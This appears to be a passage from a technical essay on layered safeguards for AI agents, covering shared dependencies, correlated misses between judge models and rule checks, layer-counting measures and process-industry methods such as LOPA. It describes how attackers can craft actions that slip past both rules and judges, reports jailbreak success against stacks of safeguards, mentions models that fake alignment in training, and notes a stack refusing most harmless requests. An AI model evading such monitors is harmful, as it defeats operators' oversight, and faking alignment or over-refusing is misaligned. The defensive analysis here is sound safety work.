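Breaking one component at a time won't reveal every dependency. Suppose the proxy gets its list of approved addresses from the log store's server, or from the gateway's server if the first is unavailable. The proxy will keep working if either server fails, but not if both do. Testers can catch this with a second round of tests, in which they break every component outside a safeguard's row at once and check that the safeguard still stops the harmful request. If it doesn't, its row is incomplete. They can then block the safeguard's network access to everything outside its row, which may expose a dependency that nobody had listed, such as a time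 server.

Testing failures at random is much less efficient. Zhai and colleagues asked CloudCanary for deployments that could survive any five failures, then disabled four random components in each, and none of the deployments failed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the researchers chose from all 30,528 devices, each test had only about a one in 78 million chance of disabling a particular pair whose joint failure would cause an outage.

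Tests also need to last long enough. A gateway that stores a login token for 12 hours will pass a test that disables the login service for ten minutes, but fail if the outage lasts overnight. The testers should wait for stored tokens and rules to expire, restart the safeguard and try again. Then they should repair the broken component using only the tools that would still work in a real failure. Meta's *Limiting the Blast Radius* describes how the company's configuration system reaches all its servers within seconds, and how a bad change can also break the internal tools that engineers need to undo it.

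A passed test is evidence about only one request, one kind of failure and one version of the system. The live system may have different settings, and an attacker may corrupt a component in a way the testers didn't try. Two judge models with the same blind spot would also pass, because each works without the other. A failed test, however, proves that a dependency exists.

### Questions for any pair of safeguards

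An operator can ask these questions about any two safeguards before drawing a graph, and again after each change:

- Keys: could one stolen key, or one broken algorithm, make both accept a forged message?
- Administrators: can any person, program or agent change both, perhaps by resetting a password or controlling a laptop?
- Policy: do both use rules from the same bundle, template or author?
- Configuration: can one change reach both before anyone has checked its effect on either?
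- Runtime: do both run in the same process, on the same machine or with the same software package?
- Supplier: could a mistake or break-in at one company disable both?
- Data source: do both rely on the same log, clock or description written by the agent?
- Recovery path: would staff need the same login service, backup or person to repair both?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the operator should add the shared component to both safeguards' rows and recalculate the minimal failure sets. "We don't know" should count as yes until someone has tested it.

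## Safeguards that miss the same harmful actions

Suppose the company in the server-maintenance example has given the gateway and the judge model different keys, machines, administrators and suppliers, and no test has found a component they share. Both may still let the agent copy the customer database if the command looks like a routine backup. In that case neither safeguard has malfunctioned, but both have missed the same action because it is hard to recognise.

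When safeguards tend to miss the same harmful actions, their failures are statistically dependent, which can't be detected from a list of components. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by writing several versions of each one.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *N-version programming*, several people separately write versions of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a large test of whether they do, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

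Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran the programs on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

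Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But failures coincided much more often than they would have if the programs had failed independently, and on some inputs eight programs failed at once.

Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that the average program failed on 0.0007 of the inputs and a majority of three failed on 0.00004. Three programs were therefore about 17 times as reliable as one. A majority of three fails when at least two programs fail, so independent programs with the same average failure rate would have failed together on about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, of the inputs. That would have made three programs almost 500 times as reliable as one.

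Some advocates of the method blamed the students' working habits. Knight and Leveson answer that a NASA-led group later tested 20 programs, written with a method close to the critics' own, and also found that failures were not independent. They add that the critics had counted identical faults rather than coincident failures. Many of the students' programs had faults in unrelated parts of the code that made them fail on the same input. Two teams that compare their safeguards' rules and find no common mistake therefore can't conclude that the rules will miss different actions.

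The method is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A company could have a model write three versions of its gateway. These might well have more in common than the students' programs did, because one model would write all three, whereas different people wrote the students' programs.

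### How difficulty makes failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and that is enough to make separately written programs fail together. In their model, θ is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. Two versions fail independently on any one input, but θ varies from one input to the next. Over all inputs,

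P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what multiplication predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So programmers who have never met will produce versions that fail together more often than multiplication predicts. Knight and Leveson's students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which is consistent with this.

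Some invented numbers show the size of the effect for safeguards. Suppose one harmful action in five is hard for judge models to recognise. Any judge misses a hard action 40% of the time and an easy one 2.5% of the time, so each judge misses 10% overall. Multiplication gives a joint miss rate of 1%. The real figure is

0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² ≈ 0.033

or 3.3%, nearly all of it from the hard actions.

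Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions produced by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. A covariance, which can be zero or negative, then replaces the variance. Suppose the second safeguard is a rule check that misses 10% of actions, whether they are hard or easy for judges. The joint miss rate is then 1%. If the rule check instead catches every action that is hard for judges and misses 12.5% of the easy ones, it still misses 10% overall, but the joint miss rate falls to 0.25%.

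This is the theoretical case for combining different kinds of safeguard. The benefit comes from safeguards that tend to miss different harmful actions, and two mechanisms can look very different to an engineer but still tend to miss the same ones.

### The joint miss rate of two safeguards

The overlap between two real safeguards can be summarised in one number. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity:

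joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmful actions that the first and second safeguards miss when each is used by itself. To find ρ, a tester runs both safeguards on the same harmful actions, records 1 for each miss and 0 for each catch, and calculates the correlation between the two lists. If ρ is 0, the misses are independent, and multiplying p₁ by p₂ gives the share of actions that both safeguards miss. If ρ is 1, the safeguards miss exactly the same actions. If ρ is negative, they miss the same action less often than they would by chance.

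For two safeguards that each miss 10%, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 almost doubles that rate, from 1% to 1.9%. A correlation of 0.4 raises it to 4.6%.

Correlation can also be low when one safeguard misses every harmful action that the other misses. Suppose one safeguard misses 5% of harmful actions and the other misses 50%, including all of that 5%. The weaker safeguard adds nothing, yet ρ is only about 0.23, because the correlation can't reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal. Testers should therefore report the largest value ρ could have taken at those miss rates, or simply the number of joint misses.

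### Multiplication-equivalent layers

The formula covers only two safeguards, and few people have an intuition for how a correlation of 0.4 affects a stack of five. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, proposes a measure that works for any number of safeguards. It is the number of independent safeguards that would produce the observed joint miss rate. This measure differs from the beta factor, the ratio that reliability engineers use for common-cause failures.

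If n independent safeguards each missed a share g of harmful actions, their joint miss rate would be g to the power n. Solving for n gives the number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*:

layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the single miss rates. For two safeguards, that is the square root of p₁p₂. Two safeguards that each miss 10% and jointly miss 1% are worth ln(0.01)/ln(0.1), or 2 layers. If they jointly miss 5%, they are worth 1.3.

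The lowest possible value is often above 1. A stack can't miss more than its best safeguard misses alone, so the floor is

floor = ln(smallest single miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor equals 1 when all the miss rates are equal and rises as they spread apart. For the pair that miss 5% and 50%, g is 0.158 and the floor is 1.62. A result of 1.62 layers for this pair means that the second safeguard catches nothing the first one misses, but a reader who didn't know the floor would think the second was contributing a good deal. Yang therefore reports the floor beside every result, and how far the result is along the range from the floor to full independence.

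If no action gets past every safeguard in the test, the logarithm is undefined, and the tester can give only a lower limit for the number of layers.

### Rules and judges on 1,119 agent actions

Yang applied the measure to five safeguards that decide whether an agent may carry out a proposed action. One was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The other four were judge models: three Claude models from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. The test contained 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

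| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Joint rate measured | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.3 |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.1 |

The rules were less accurate than the second judge, but pairing them with the first judge instead cut the joint miss rate to a quarter of the two judges' rate. Across all combinations, any two judges counted as about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge as about 1.9 to 2.1. These ranges treat an action as missed unless a safeguard blocks it outright. The floors were at most 1.17, too low to explain the difference. All four judges together counted as only 1.65 layers.

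A safeguard's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. Yang took each possible group of three judges and counted the harmful actions that the group missed but one more safeguard caught. Over the four groups, the rules added 86 catches and a fourth judge added 22. Adding rules for cloud systems then cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but this added no catches because the judges in each group already stopped everything the new rules caught.

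#### Sending an action to a person

Each safeguard could also answer "review", which sends the action to a person. This counts as a catch only if someone is there to look, and the study had no human reviewers. GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other safeguards each did so between 2 and 17 times.

GPT-5.5 misses only 1.4% of harmful actions and is easily the best judge if sending an action to human review counts as catching it, but it misses 9.8% and is an ordinary judge if not. This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that sent actions to review most often. An operator should count reviews as catches only if a person will see the request in time and has better evidence than the judge had. Otherwise, a judge could earn a perfect score by sending every action to review, even if nobody read the requests.

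#### Actions the rules were not written for

The rules missed 13.4% of harmful actions overall, but the rate varied widely across the three collections of test actions. They missed about 6% in each of the two collections that had been used to improve them. Yang, who developed the software that contains the rules, had tuned them on one of these collections. The project team wrote the other later and added a rule whenever one of its actions exposed a gap. The third collection covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud identity and software supply chains, and there they missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%.

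The rules' near-perfect independence from the judges seems to come partly from combining the collections. Most of the rules' misses are in the third collection, where the judges did comparatively well, so the combined figures make the two kinds of safeguard look more complementary than they are within the second or third. They look even more complementary in the first, where no harmful action got past both, but Yang tuned the rules on that collection. When Yang compares actions only with others from the same collection, the odds that the rules miss an action are about two to four times as high if a judge has missed it, though the numbers are too small to rule out chance. But if actions sent for review count as caught, Yang's figures imply that three of the four judges each missed between one and three of those 87 harmful actions, and that the rules missed all of those too.

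Yang also tested the safeguards on a collection of risky scripts from another research team. The rules missed 77% of them and the judges missed 60% to 73%. Pairing the rules with a judge got a little under halfway from the floor to independence, while pairing two judges got less than a fifth of the way. The rules still added more variety than a second judge did, but they fell well short of a second full layer.

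#### Why independence was not established

Two safeguards can depend on each other a good deal even when a small sample shows a correlation near zero. Yang therefore counted two safeguards as independent only if the data showed that a miss by one at most doubled or halved the odds of a miss by the other. Yang set this standard before testing for independence, but after analysing an earlier set of the judges' answers, which could have influenced the choice. None of the four pairs of rules and judge met the standard. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were consistent with a miss by one changing the odds of a miss by the other to anything from a third to ten times what they would otherwise be.

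All four pairs met a looser standard that Yang had chosen at the same time, but two judges whose misses clearly overlapped also met it, so Yang discarded it. Yang correctly concludes that the study detected no coupling between the rules and the judges, but did not establish that they are independent.

Yang's study also used fixed collections of actions, with nobody trying to get past the safeguards. An attacker who learns the rules can write an action that matches none of them and word it to mislead the judge. Two layers may protect much less against someone who searches for actions that both miss than their results on a fixed collection suggest.

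### Language models that make the same mistakes

In Yang's test, pairing judges from different companies worked no better than pairing two Claude models. Yang added a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and paired it with each of the other four. Each pair was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

Larger studies of language models have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

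In that study, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A customer who bought both as independent judges because they came from different companies would have had practically one judge on those questions.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, but an operator needs the joint miss rate, which is how often both are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that by measuring how much the mistakes of 130 models overlapped beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. Among models from different developers, grouped by similar accuracy, the overlap was larger in the more accurate groups. It rose only slightly on harder questions,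 so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Judges also gave higher scores to models that made the same mistakes as they did, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. This happens because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. An operator should therefore compare a judge's mistakes with those of the agent's own model, as well as with those of the other judges, because an agent and a judge that make the same mistakes can both classify a disastrous command as harmless.

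Adding many judges doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli estimates that the panel's votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and that adding any number of similar judges would not raise this above 2.6. The best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel.

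Kohli's figure of 2.2 votes comes from a formula for majority votes, so it does not mean 2.2 multiplication-equivalent layers. The same 51 joint errors make the nine judges worth about 2.6 of those layers. Some of the errors may be matters of opinion, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and people often disagreed, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between nine and 2.6.

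The training that makes models safe may follow the same pattern. Dung and Mai compare alignment techniques by argument rather than experiment. They conclude that three techniques that fit easily into current practice share five of the seven failure modes considered, including a model that only pretends to be aligned during training. These techniques train a model on ratings from people, ratings from another AI, or labels from a weaker model. Combining debate between AI systems with direct changes to a model's internal representations looks more promising, because only one of the seven failure modes defeats both: alignment training that generalises in dangerous ways. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

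### What "failing together" means under attack

An attacker complicates the measurement, because the attacker chooses the inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards around a chat model, against people trying to get harmful answers out of it. They point out that "these two safeguards fail together" can refer to three different quantities:

| What the tester holds fixed | Question |
|---|---|
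| The harmful request, with wording tailored to each safeguard | Can an attacker get the same requests past both? |
| The exact wording | Do both miss the same input? |
| Nothing, since the attacker works on the whole stack | How often does the complete system fail? |

The joint miss formula applies to the second row. Researchers who attack each safeguard separately and then correlate the results are measuring the first row. Neither the first row nor the second determines the third.

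The seven safeguards worked in quite different ways. Two filters looked for unusual text. A guard model classified requests and answers as safe or harmful. Two detectors, called probes, read the chat model's internal activity at different depths. Another added an instruction encouraging the model to refuse. The last tried several slightly altered copies of the request and followed the majority of the responses.

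#### A control with no safeguards

For the first quantity, the 15 pairs of safeguards had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, leaving out the guard model, which blocked almost everything. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than they seem, because runs with no safeguards were similarly correlated. When the researchers ran the same attack three times on the chat model alone, the runs succeeded on many of the same requests, and the correlation between two runs averaged 0.62 over the three possible pairs.

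No pair of safeguards exceeded that control by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and attacks on them will succeed repeatedly whatever surrounds the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that this difference in difficulty explains 71% of the correlation by one method and 83% by another. On a second chat model that refused more readily, it explained 34%, so the share found on one model can't be assumed to hold for others. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how the study measured difficulty and counted reviews.

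Two safeguards can miss the same harmful action because they share a flaw or because the action is hard to catch. The action gets through either way, but the best fix depends on the cause. Replacing one safeguard with another of a different brand can remove a shared flaw. If the action is hard for every available safeguard to catch, the better remedy is to remove the agent's ability to attempt it.

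#### Safeguards that did nothing

For the second quantity, one text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 on 800 shared inputs, because neither blocked any of them. Both passed on all of the chat model's output, so each was also perfectly correlated with having no safeguard at all. Two other safeguards blocked so little that they were nearly as bad.

Testers can catch this by including a run with no safeguard in every comparison. That run also helps them avoid the opposite mistake of crediting a safeguard with preventing harm that would not have occurred. On the second chat model, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 inputs, but almost none of those inputs would have produced a harmful answer without the probe.

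#### The complete stack

With the guard model removed, an attack on the other six safeguards together succeeded on 57% of requests. The researchers had predicted 47% by counting the requests on which separate attacks had beaten all six. An attack on the best of the six alone succeeded on 65%, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points.

The prediction of 47% made the stack look safer than it was, since the measured figure was 57%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Some of it probably arises because their prediction counts a request only if six separate attacks all succeeded, and attacks sometimes fail by chance. A pair of text filters that blocked almost nothing showed a similar gap, 65% predicted against 72% measured, even though those filters hardly interacted.

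The guard model cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, and it was the only safeguard that seemed to make the others unnecessary. But a second kind of attack got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the effort. Safeguards also block harmless requests. In one test, the full stack of seven refused 83% of them, although the researchers had predicted 60% from the separate results. An agent that refused so many harmless requests would be too impractical to use.

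These experiments used two small chat models from 2023 and no agents, so the percentages won't apply to a company's tool gateway. The company would still need a control and a test of the assembled system.

### Testing a company's own stack

The company in the example could collect harmful actions that are possible on its own servers, including ones its rules have never covered, and send each action to every safeguard separately. It should record every verdict, not just the first refusal, and count how many actions get past both safeguards in each pair and how many get past all the safeguards. The people who write the test actions should not also write the rules.

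The number of test actions limits how low a joint miss rate the company can claim. If none of n harmful actions gets past the stack, the 95% upper confidence bound on the joint miss rate is about 3/n. The company therefore needs 300 actions with no joint misses to claim a rate of at most about 1%, and 3,000 to claim at most about 0.1%. In Yang's first collection, none of 129 harmful actions got past both the rules and a judge, which is compatible with a joint miss rate as high as 2.3%.

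Testing a claim that safeguards miss only one in a billion harmful actions would take three billion harmful actions. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. Anyone who multiplies ten small miss rates to get one in ten billion is assuming that the safeguards fail independently, which no test could have confirmed.

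The results also stop applying when a model changes, which can happen without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions, and usually only a field in the log showed the switch. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while a separate run with the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. But Sonnet 4.6 also wrongly stopped 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. A company that swapped one for the other would have a different stack, so it should log which model gives each verdict to detect such changes.

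### Different mechanisms and competent ones

Yang's pairs show that a safeguard with a different mechanism can catch more of the harmful actions that a judge misses. One judge missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, and the company would need a second safeguard to catch those. A second judge missed 29 of the 59, or 49%, although it missed only 10.5% of harmful actions overall. The rules missed 7 of the 59, or 12%, which is about as often as they missed the other harmful actions.

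A safeguard whose misses are independent of the first judge's will miss the same share of those 59 actions as of any others, so it beats the second judge only if its own miss rate is below 49%. The rules missed about 6% of familiar actions, far fewer than the second judge, but 52.9% of unfamiliar ones. At that rate, even fully independent rules would do slightly worse than the second judge, despite the misses it shares with the first.

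A company that already has one judge should usually look for a different kind of safeguard before adding another judge, and then check that the new safeguard catches the actions the company fears. More rules are worth writing if they cover actions the judge misses. Rules for actions it already catches will improve the rules' own score but not the joint miss rate.

How well a safeguard works also depends on the harmful action. In the server-maintenance example, the network proxy blocks the copy because the outside address is not on its list of allowed addresses, however innocent the command looks. It therefore complements a judge very well, since the judge has to tell a backup from a theft. If the agent deletes the database instead, no traffic leaves the network, and the proxy misses the action every time.

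## Counting the safeguards that survive a failure

To find out what protection remains after someone has taken over the agent or stolen an administrator's password, an operator can count the *surviving safeguards*, the ones that still work after a named component has failed. The count requires no probabilities, only a list of the safeguards and what each one depends on. A joint miss rate doesn't show what remains after such a failure, because it describes a stack of safeguards while all of them are working.

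### The counting procedure

1. Name one harmful action, such as copying the customer database to an outside address.
2. List the safeguards that could each stop that action without help from the others.
3. Assume that the agent and its runtime are compromised, and strike out every safeguard that depends on them.
4. Assume that one remaining component has failed as well, and count the safeguards that still work. Restore it and repeat for the next component.
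5. Report the lowest count and the component that caused it, with separate figures for safeguards that prevent the harm and those that detect it.

The second step excludes anything that only helps another safeguard. Suppose the logging system could raise an alarm, but an engineer then had to block the agent at the gateway. The alarm would not count as a separate safeguard, because it could not stop the agent without the gateway.

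Even an automatic halt has to come before the data has been copied. A 200-gigabyte database takes about 27 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection, so a halt after one minute would protect more than 95% of it. A 50-megabyte customer list would be copied in less than half a second. The example below assumes the larger database. Logging stays on the list, but under detection, because some data will have left before the agent stops.

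In the third step, the operator checks what else an attacker gains by compromising the runtime. If the runtime holds a token that can change the gateway's settings, the gateway fails too. A judge model that relies on the agent's own explanation of its actions may also fail, because a compromised agent can lie. The example assumes neither problem exists.

### The count for the server-maintenance agent

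If the runtime, R, fails, the program check stops working and four of the five safeguards remain. The table shows what happens if one more component fails.

| Lost in addition to R | Prevention left | Detection left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gateway, judge, proxy | Logging and halt | 4 |
| A, the administrator account | Proxy | None | 1 |
| B, the policy bundle | Judge, proxy | Logging and halt | 3 |
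| K, the signing key | Judge, proxy | Logging and halt | 3 |
| M, the model provider | Gateway, proxy | Logging and halt | 3 |
| N, the network team's account | Gateway, judge | Logging and halt | 3 |
| S, the log store | Gateway, judge, proxy | None | 3 |

The company should report that the worst further failure, the loss of A, leaves only one of the five safeguards, a preventive one. Reporting the average over the six further losses, about 2.7 surviving safeguards, would be reassuring but would hide which account matters most.

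The answer is worse for deletion of the database, which the proxy can't stop. The loss of R and A then leaves nothing.

The cheapest improvement is to give the judge model's service and the logging system their own administrator accounts, so that A controls only the gateway. Any single further loss then leaves three safeguards against the copy, so the company has raised its lowest count from one to three without buying a new safeguard. It could still lose all detection at once through the log store or the logging system's new account, so it may want a second, separate log.

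An attacker may not stop after one more component. The next table gives the lowest count for each number of further losses.

| Further losses after R | With the shared account | With separate accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With the shared account, the count reaches zero when A and N fail. A, N and R together are one of the minimal failure sets found earlier.

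### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a well-established method for deciding which safeguards count in chemical plants and refineries. A book on the method came out in 2001, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). AIChE's *LOPA* describes a simplified method that uses order-of-magnitude estimates and examines one cause and one consequence at a time.

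In LOPA, the cause of a potential accident is called the *initiating event*. Suppose the gauge on a petrol tank sticks once in ten years, so the pump keeps filling a full tank. If two independent protection layers each fail one time in ten, the tank overflows about once in a thousand years. Each layer has a credit, or risk reduction factor, of 10.

British regulators and industry set out the rules for such layers after a petrol tank overflowed and caused the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. Their guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, requires a layer to meet three conditions:

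- It must be able to prevent the consequence without any other layer.
- It must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers.
- People must be able to check, through tests and records, that it still works.

A safeguard must be independent of the initiating event to earn credit, which rules out more safeguards than you might expect. If the tank gauge has stuck, an alarm that uses the same gauge earns no credit. If a valve has jammed open, an alarm that prompts an operator to close it earns no credit either.

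The simplest form of LOPA requires equally strict independence between layers, so two layers that share a sensor, a valve or a human operator count as one. The guidance also allows a more detailed analysis that requires only "sufficient" independence, but analysts must then examine how each part can fail, typically with techniques such as fault trees.

For an AI agent, the initiating event is the agent's compromise. This also disables the program check, just as the stuck gauge disables its alarm. Of the four remaining safeguards, the gateway, the judge and the logging system share account A, so they would count as one layer under the simplest form of LOPA, and the proxy would count as another. Two describes this design better than four, because an attacker who already controls the runtime needs only two more accounts to defeat all four.

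The consultancy Primatech notes that a safeguard may qualify for one scenario and not for another. The company should therefore repeat the count for other ways in which the same harm could begin:

| How the scenario starts | Safeguards left | Lowest count after one more loss |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text misleads the model, but the runtime is sound | 5 | 2, if A fails |
| An attacker takes over the runtime | 4 | 1, if A fails |
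| Staff sign a bundle that permits the copy | 3 | 1, if A fails |
| An intruder steals A | 2 | 1, if R, B, K or N fails |

The initiating event can also share a cause with a safeguard that looks separate. The first edition of IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in process plants (IEC, 2003), gives the example of a control system and a protection system built from similar equipment, where the fault that makes the control system fail may already have disabled the protection. An agent and a judge that run on the same model have this problem if the text that misleads one also misleads the other. The standard adds that analysts may be unable to recognise such a cause until the design is finished, so they may have to revise their first assessment.

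LOPA's arithmetic is easy, but people often apply it to layers that don't qualify. Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined early studies by fuel-site operators, the subject of its *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, and the Buncefield guidance lists the errors it found. Some studies took credit twice for tasks done by the same people, and some did not consider common-cause failures. *Is It Really an Independent Protection Layer?* reports frequent confusion among analysts over more than 15 years. According to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), the method relies on rigid rules to keep its definitions simple and standard. A company that counts safeguards around an agent will probably also be tempted to bend the rules when the answer is inconvenient.

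### Credit for systems that share parts

A plant usually has two automatic systems. The *basic process control system* keeps temperatures, flows and levels within their normal range, and the *safety instrumented system* shuts the plant down when something goes wrong. Engineers have long argued about how much credit to give protective functions in the control system, since its own failure may have caused the problem.

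The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 required the credit for a control system not built to the safety standards to be below 10. It also required common-cause failures between layers to be "sufficiently low in comparison to the overall safety integrity requirements", but it gave no number for this and allowed a qualitative assessment.

The second edition, from 2016, is more specific. Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a member of the standard's committee, explains in a podcast that each protective function in the control system can earn a credit of at most 10. If the control system's failure starts the scenario, only one other function in that system counts; otherwise, two can count.

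Marszal gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes, which can overheat and burst if the flow drops. The control system regulates the flow, sounds an alarm when the tubes get too hot, and turns the flame down when the flow is low. If the flow dropped because a separately controlled pump failed, analysts can count both the alarm and the flame control as safeguards. If the control system itself caused the low flow, they can count only one, probably the alarm, because the flame control uses the same flow sensor that was involved in the failure.

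The limit of two comes from fault trees. Marszal reports that two functions sharing only the control system's processor can still reduce the risk a hundredfold, but that the shared processor prevents a thousandfold reduction. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each function fails one time in ten, including one time in a thousand because of the processor. Two functions then fail together about 1.08% of the time, close to the 1% expected if their failures were independent. Three fail together about 0.20% of the time, twice the expected 0.1%, and the processor causes half of those failures.

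A standby controller doesn't count as another layer. According to the standard, a "hot backup" shares components such as firmware and diagnostics with the main controller. Marszal adds that the system switches to the backup only if it detects that the main controller has failed. Similarly, a second copy of the tool gateway helps if the first copy crashes, but not if the first copy keeps running and allows everything.

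The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes how plants have gradually connected their control and safety systems. In the oldest designs, the two have separate networks, controllers and workstations, often from different suppliers. Later designs put both on one network, still later ones let engineers program both from one workstation, and a few run both on the same controller. The association warns that one person or team may then design, change and maintain both systems, so the company has to take more care to keep the work on each independent. It recommends measures such as separate documents, procedures and teams.

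Agent platforms can easily merge safeguards in the same way. If one product supplies the gateway, the judge service and the logs through a single console, the process-industry rule would allow credit for at most two of them, and for only one if the scenario starts with a failure of the product. That is reasonable for accidental faults, but an attacker who controls the console can disable all three, so none should receive credit in that scenario.

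IEC's 2003 text also covers devices used for both ordinary control and safety. Designers may not share a device this way if its failure would cause the emergency, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. A program check inside an agent's runtime is an example of such sharing. For one class of general-purpose controller adapted to safety work, the same edition required that the system "does not use artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration", so a judge model would not have qualified.

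### The beta factor

The simplest form of LOPA withholds credit when safeguards share a component. Engineers who want to quantify the dependence instead often use the *beta factor*, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its partner.

Suppose two similar safeguards each fail with probability p when needed. The model divides p into two parts:

- a shared part, βp, in which both safeguards fail together
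- a separate part, (1 − β)p, in which each fails independently of the other

Both safeguards fail if the shared cause occurs or if both separate failures occur, so

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

This is a close approximation for small p, because it ignores only the rare cases in which both things happen.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. Their sum is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the 0.0001 from multiplication alone. On the earlier measure, the two safeguards count as about 1.5 multiplication-equivalent layers.

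Yang points out that β is a ratio and doesn't say how many layers a stack is worth. The same β can correspond to quite different numbers of layers:

| p | β | Joint failure | If independent | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0181 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00108 | 0.0001 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.000101 | 0.000001 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000198 | 0.0001 | 1.9 |

As individual safeguards improve, the shared cause accounts for a larger share of joint failures. Reducing each safeguard's failure probability p from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the joint failure rate only about tenfold, whereas it would cut the rate a hundredfold if the two safeguards were independent.

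A third safeguard with the same shared cause of failure barely helps. At p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, it lowers the joint failure rate from 0.00108 to about 0.00100, because the basic model assumes that the shared cause disables every safeguard in the group. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) note in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* that sometimes only two or three components out of four fail together, and they describe a version of the model that allows for this.

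### How IEC 61508 scores β

IEC 61508, a more general safety standard, includes a checklist for estimating β when a plant has no data of its own. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) counts 37 questions in the checklist. They cover eight kinds of defence, including physical separation, different technologies, staff training and control of temperature and corrosion.

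1. The engineer answers each question yes or no. One asks whether the channels (the duplicate sets of equipment) have separately routed signal cables, and another whether different people maintain each channel at different times.
2. Each "yes" earns points, and the number depends on whether diagnostic tests can reveal dangerous faults.
3. The engineer adds up the points and looks up β in a table, where a higher score gives a lower β.

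Hauge and colleagues report that the method can give a β of 0.5% to 5% for the controllers that make decisions, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. They complain that a real improvement in separation may leave β unchanged. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found no stated basis for the points. Their version adds 33 questions and multiplies the score by a maximum β of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on whether the organisation's safety culture is strong, moderate or poor. Two assessors who agree on every checklist answer but judge the safety culture differently could therefore reach values of β that differ by a factor of three.

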